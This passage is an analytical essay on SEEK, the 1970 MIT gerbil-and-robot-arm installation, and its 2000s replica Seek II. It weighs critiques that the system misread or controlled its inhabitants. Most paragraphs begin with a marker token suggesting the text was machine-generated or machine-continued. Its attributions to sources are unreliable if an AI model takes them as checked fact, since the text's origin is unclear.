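Lütticken uses the distinction for later artworks, but it fits SEEK well. The stored model described the *Umgebung*, giving a position for every block. To a gerbil, the same block could have been a lookout, an obstacle or one side of a shelter, depending on what the animal was doing. The computer could not have distinguished these uses with a cut-off distance.

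Negroponte could have replied that he knew this. In *Soft Architecture Machines* he argued that observers bring context to a situation and cannot find it in the signals alone. He borrowed the example of "get undressed", which means one thing in a doctor's office and another in the back seat of a car. He also criticised Jay Forrester for wanting a computer simulation of cities that would work for New York, Calcutta or a gold-rush camp once someone had adjusted the parameters. He admitted that every one of his own group's projects in the book "does something badly that humans do well".

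The group was just as modest in 1970, when it wrote in the exhibition catalogue that SEEK dealt with "elementary uncertainties in a simple-minded fashion". Thomas Dreher quotes the statement in his history of computer art for IASLonline. Negroponte made a similar concession when he used the word "assumption" in his caption.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the group believed it understood gerbils. It is a weaker defense of the claim that the resulting arrangement reflected how the animals used the pen, because that claim depends on the assumption being right often enough. Visitors may also have missed the group's modesty. Dreher writes that the talk of artificial intelligence led people to expect an arm that reacted directly to what the animals did.

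### Living things as disturbances

The objection about control does not depend on whether the programmers guessed well. Huhtamo (2003), in *WEB STALKER SEEK AARON*, describes a system that arranged blocks according to pre-programmed schemes and was supposed to respond intelligently to the "noise" the gerbils made. Huhtamo at least partly means the sound of paws on the blocks, though no other account of SEEK mentions a microphone. In information theory, however, noise is anything that corrupts a signal. That sense fits the objection, because if the stored arrangement is the signal, anything a gerbil does to the blocks is an error.

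Kenneth Baker made a version of this complaint at the time of the exhibition. In his Artforum review, he rejected the whole cybernetic picture of experience that the show was promoting. In rcmparis's paraphrase, he thought this picture was only a mechanical model "with better manners".

Lütticken applies this kind of criticism directly to SEEK, calling it a cybernetic and behaviourist system. Behaviourist psychology explains conduct through stimuli and observable responses, without reference to what goes on in the mind. Lütticken sees SEEK as a demonstration of computerised feedback that had implications for human society, not as a proposal for the perfect gerbil habitat.

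Lütticken reaches this conclusion through something Burnham wrote in 1969 about Hans Haacke, who had recently exhibited hatching chicks. Burnham reported that Haacke was planning more complete animal "ecologies", which would draw information from animals' normal activities in their environments. In the next sentence, Burnham described Haacke's plan for a computer that would gather statistics about museum visitors, apparently as an example of the same thing. Lütticken finds this reductive but points out that a feedback model can be applied to any creature. He then asks what separates visitors answering Haacke's questions from gerbils tussling with a robotic arm.

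One answer is that visitors, unlike the gerbils, could have lied to Haacke's terminal, ignored it or walked out. They could also have seen what the machine produced from their answers, on a display that Haacke planned. However, Lütticken is comparing two plans, because Haacke's piece never worked and carried an out-of-order sign for the whole show.

The label "behaviourist" only partly fits SEEK, and it suits the mechanism better than Negroponte's intentions. The program ignored whatever was going on in the gerbils' minds, but it also ignored most of their behavior, since it registered only the blocks. No account describes the group as trying to train the gerbils with rewards or punishments. Negroponte wrote in *Soft Architecture Machines* that intelligent behavior goes beyond stimulus-and-response psychology because it depends on assumptions about the state of the world.

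The makers' best reply to the charge of control is that SEEK's rule was the opposite of what someone would design to hold gerbils to a fixed layout. An ordinary regulator keeps correcting for as long as there is an error. A heater with a thermostat, for example, runs longer the further the room has cooled. By Negroponte's description, SEEK undid small changes but accepted large ones, so if a gerbil pushed a block right across a passage, SEEK left it there and changed the plan to match.

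The reply is weaker if the 1972 Electronics Australia article is right that the computer was meant to keep the original plan intact if possible. Negroponte's general aims still count in his favor, because he wanted to free residents from architects. Huhtamo also quotes his 1969 demand that designers should not have to use "machine-oriented codes" to address a computer; the machine was supposed to learn people's language.

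But giving way to the occupants does not rule out control. Lütticken cites the critic Brian Holmes, who distinguishes the "hardliners of military cybernetics", who believed the right environment could produce any organism they chose, from a "hippie" version that the counterculture took up. In *Cybernetics and the Internet*, a message announcing his review of Lutz Dammbeck's documentary *Das Netz*, Holmes (2008) finds a similar division in how economies have worked since 1945. Under command and control, managers use feedback to reach a fixed target, such as a production figure. Under the more flexible approach that spread in the 1980s and 1990s, they allow for each person's motives and fit those motives to the organisation's needs.

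SEEK's two responses to a moved block resemble Holmes's two kinds of management, though his message does not mention SEEK. Putting the block back maintains a fixed target, while straightening it in its new place incorporates the gerbil's action into the plan according to the machine's rules. Holmes sees the flexible approach as another way of organising people, so in his view a system can accept much of what its occupants do and still govern them.

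### Dammbeck's replica

Dammbeck, a painter and filmmaker born in Leipzig in 1948, has done more than anyone else to give the objection about control a visual form. He began working with computers and their history in 1999, when the Dresden University of Fine Arts appointed him to set up a class in new media. In 2001 he began researching the relationship between art and technology for *Das Netz*, and during that research he came across "Software". According to Spector Books, which publishes his book on SEEK, he came to wonder whether artists had merely lent glamour to machines that scientists and engineers had built for the military.

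Dammbeck and a team started building the replica, *Seek II*, in 2006. Lars Vaupel wrote the software, Felix Härtel did the metalwork, the behavioral biologist René Weinandy advised, and the gerbils came from the Martin Luther University in Halle-Wittenberg. *Seek II*, a page from ZKM, the art and media centre in Karlsruhe that exhibited the work, mentions re-enactments in 2007 and 2009.

A gerbil died during one of the exhibitions. Mainzer gives no cause or date in *Seek II*, a catalogue entry for the same centre, but notes that Dammbeck's three-part video documentary shows the animal being stuffed and the machine being built.

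In 2021 Dammbeck's team revised the installation to bring it closer to the MIT original. ZKM showed it in the 2023 exhibition "Renaissance 3.0", with documents and other objects that turned the room into an archive. Dammbeck's book, *Seek. Der Golem geht um*, came out in German that November. He also made a film about the original and the re-enactments. ZKM dates the film to 2017, while the streaming service Sooner dates it to 2009.

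The replica's software seems to work differently from Negroponte's program. According to Mainzer, it evaluates the gerbils' behavior and tries to predict what they will do, so that the arm can restore the original layout and counteract the animals in advance.

| | SEEK, by Negroponte's account | *Seek II*, by Mainzer's account |
|---|---|---|
| What the software works on | Positions of blocks | The gerbils' behavior |
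| A gerbil moves a block slightly | The arm puts it back | The arm puts it back |
| A gerbil moves a block a long way | The arm straightens it in its new place | The arm puts it back |
| Before a gerbil acts | Nothing | The software predicts the act and the arm tries to counteract it |

Mainzer does not explain how an arm could counteract a push before it happens. The aim is clear, though, and closer to the Electronics Australia version of SEEK, with its instruction to preserve the plan, than to Negroponte's. But even in the magazine's version, the computer dealt with disturbances only after they occurred.

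This limits what *Seek II* can show about 1970. The success or failure of its predictions depends on Vaupel's software, and any appearance that it suppresses the gerbils may arise because Dammbeck's team removed the one response that let them prevail. The replica is good evidence of how an artist in the 2000s understood SEEK, and it makes the objection about control much easier to see than the original would have.

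It could still be informative about the animals. Gerbils in a similar pen with similar blocks should climb, topple and burrow much the same way whatever the program. If the team had counted how many blocks the gerbils moved in an hour, the figure would help settle whether the arm could have kept up in 1970. Neither ZKM nor Mainzer gives such a count.

The number of animals would also have to match, and the sources disagree on it. Sooner's *The Netz*, a synopsis of Dammbeck's film, gives 25 gerbils for the original, while Hess's editorial gives four. IASLonline gives 500, almost certainly a confusion with the number of blocks. Dreher identifies SEEK's computer as an Interdata Model 3, which makes it even less likely that the exhibition's troubled PDP-8 ran the installation.

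### Gerbils as stand-ins for people

ZKM links SEEK to present-day surveillance. On its page about the work, it describes machine monitoring of individuals and groups and the analysis of very large data sets as established ways of directing what people think and do. It calls the original a "behaviorist experimental platform" and says that analysing the animals was meant to make human actions predictable. Mainzer sees the replica as suggesting a dystopian future in which people take the place of the mice.

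The gerbils could have stood in for people either as residents in a small model of a building or as a sample whose behavior was supposed to reveal something about human behavior.

The gerbils clearly stood in for residents. Negroponte wrote about unpredictable human needs in his catalogue text, and Dreher reasonably calls the installation a rudimentary model of a social system. There is much less reason to think the gerbils were a sample, as Ashton argued against Burnham. SEEK's program could not tell one gerbil from another. A surveillance system that keeps files on individuals is more like *Seek II*, where the software at least studies the animals.

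Even so, the gerbils' role is open to criticism. Closed Worlds asks whether SEEK implies that people disturb the city and so create the need for a "custodial mechanism" to deal with them. In SEEK the plan comes first, and the residents appear as the source of departures from it. The group's choice of animal reinforces this, because a gerbil cannot explain why it moved a block, so the machine could only interpret the result. With URBAN5, the architect and the computer could at least exchange questions and answers, however badly.

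Negroponte could fairly answer that this was the point of SEEK. People also rearrange rooms without explaining why, and a responsive building would have to cope with that. But human residents can explain their changes if asked, and SEEK, which housed gerbils, could not test when to ask them.

### Would a better model of the gerbils have helped?

If SEEK had perfect knowledge of gerbils, it could predict an hour ahead that one would want to get through to the far corner of the pen. It could then clear a path before the gerbil set out, or stack blocks in its way. The objection that SEEK misread its inhabitants would not apply in either case, because the machine would have understood the gerbil correctly. The objection that it controlled them would still apply in full if it used that knowledge to block the gerbil's way.

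The helpful machine, which gives the gerbil what it wants, is a harder case. That may be enough for a gerbil, but it probably is not for a person, because the machine still decides when to act and the resident cannot refuse. Dreher describes a later project that raises the same problem. Between 1976 and 1979 Cedric Price worked with John and Julia Frazer on Generator, a building with movable parts, a permanent crane and sensors that recorded how people used the parts. Computer programs were to propose new arrangements, and the crane would carry them out. John Frazer expected these proposals to be better than the users' own plans. If he was right, users would have had good reason to accept them, but whether the system controlled its users would still depend on what happened when they refused a proposal.

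So a better model would have answered the objection that SEEK misread its inhabitants, but much of the objection to control would have remained, because the gerbils could not leave. In the same year as "Software", Haacke bought ten tortoises from a pet shop and released them in the countryside of southern France, a work that Lütticken describes as allowing motions to "trace their own paths". Without going that far, the group could have built a tunnel from the pen to a second one with the same blocks and no arm, and counted the hours the gerbils spent in each. If they had spent, say, 20 hours a day in the pen without the arm, the group would have learned that the gerbils preferred to be left alone, without having to guess what they wanted done with any of the blocks.
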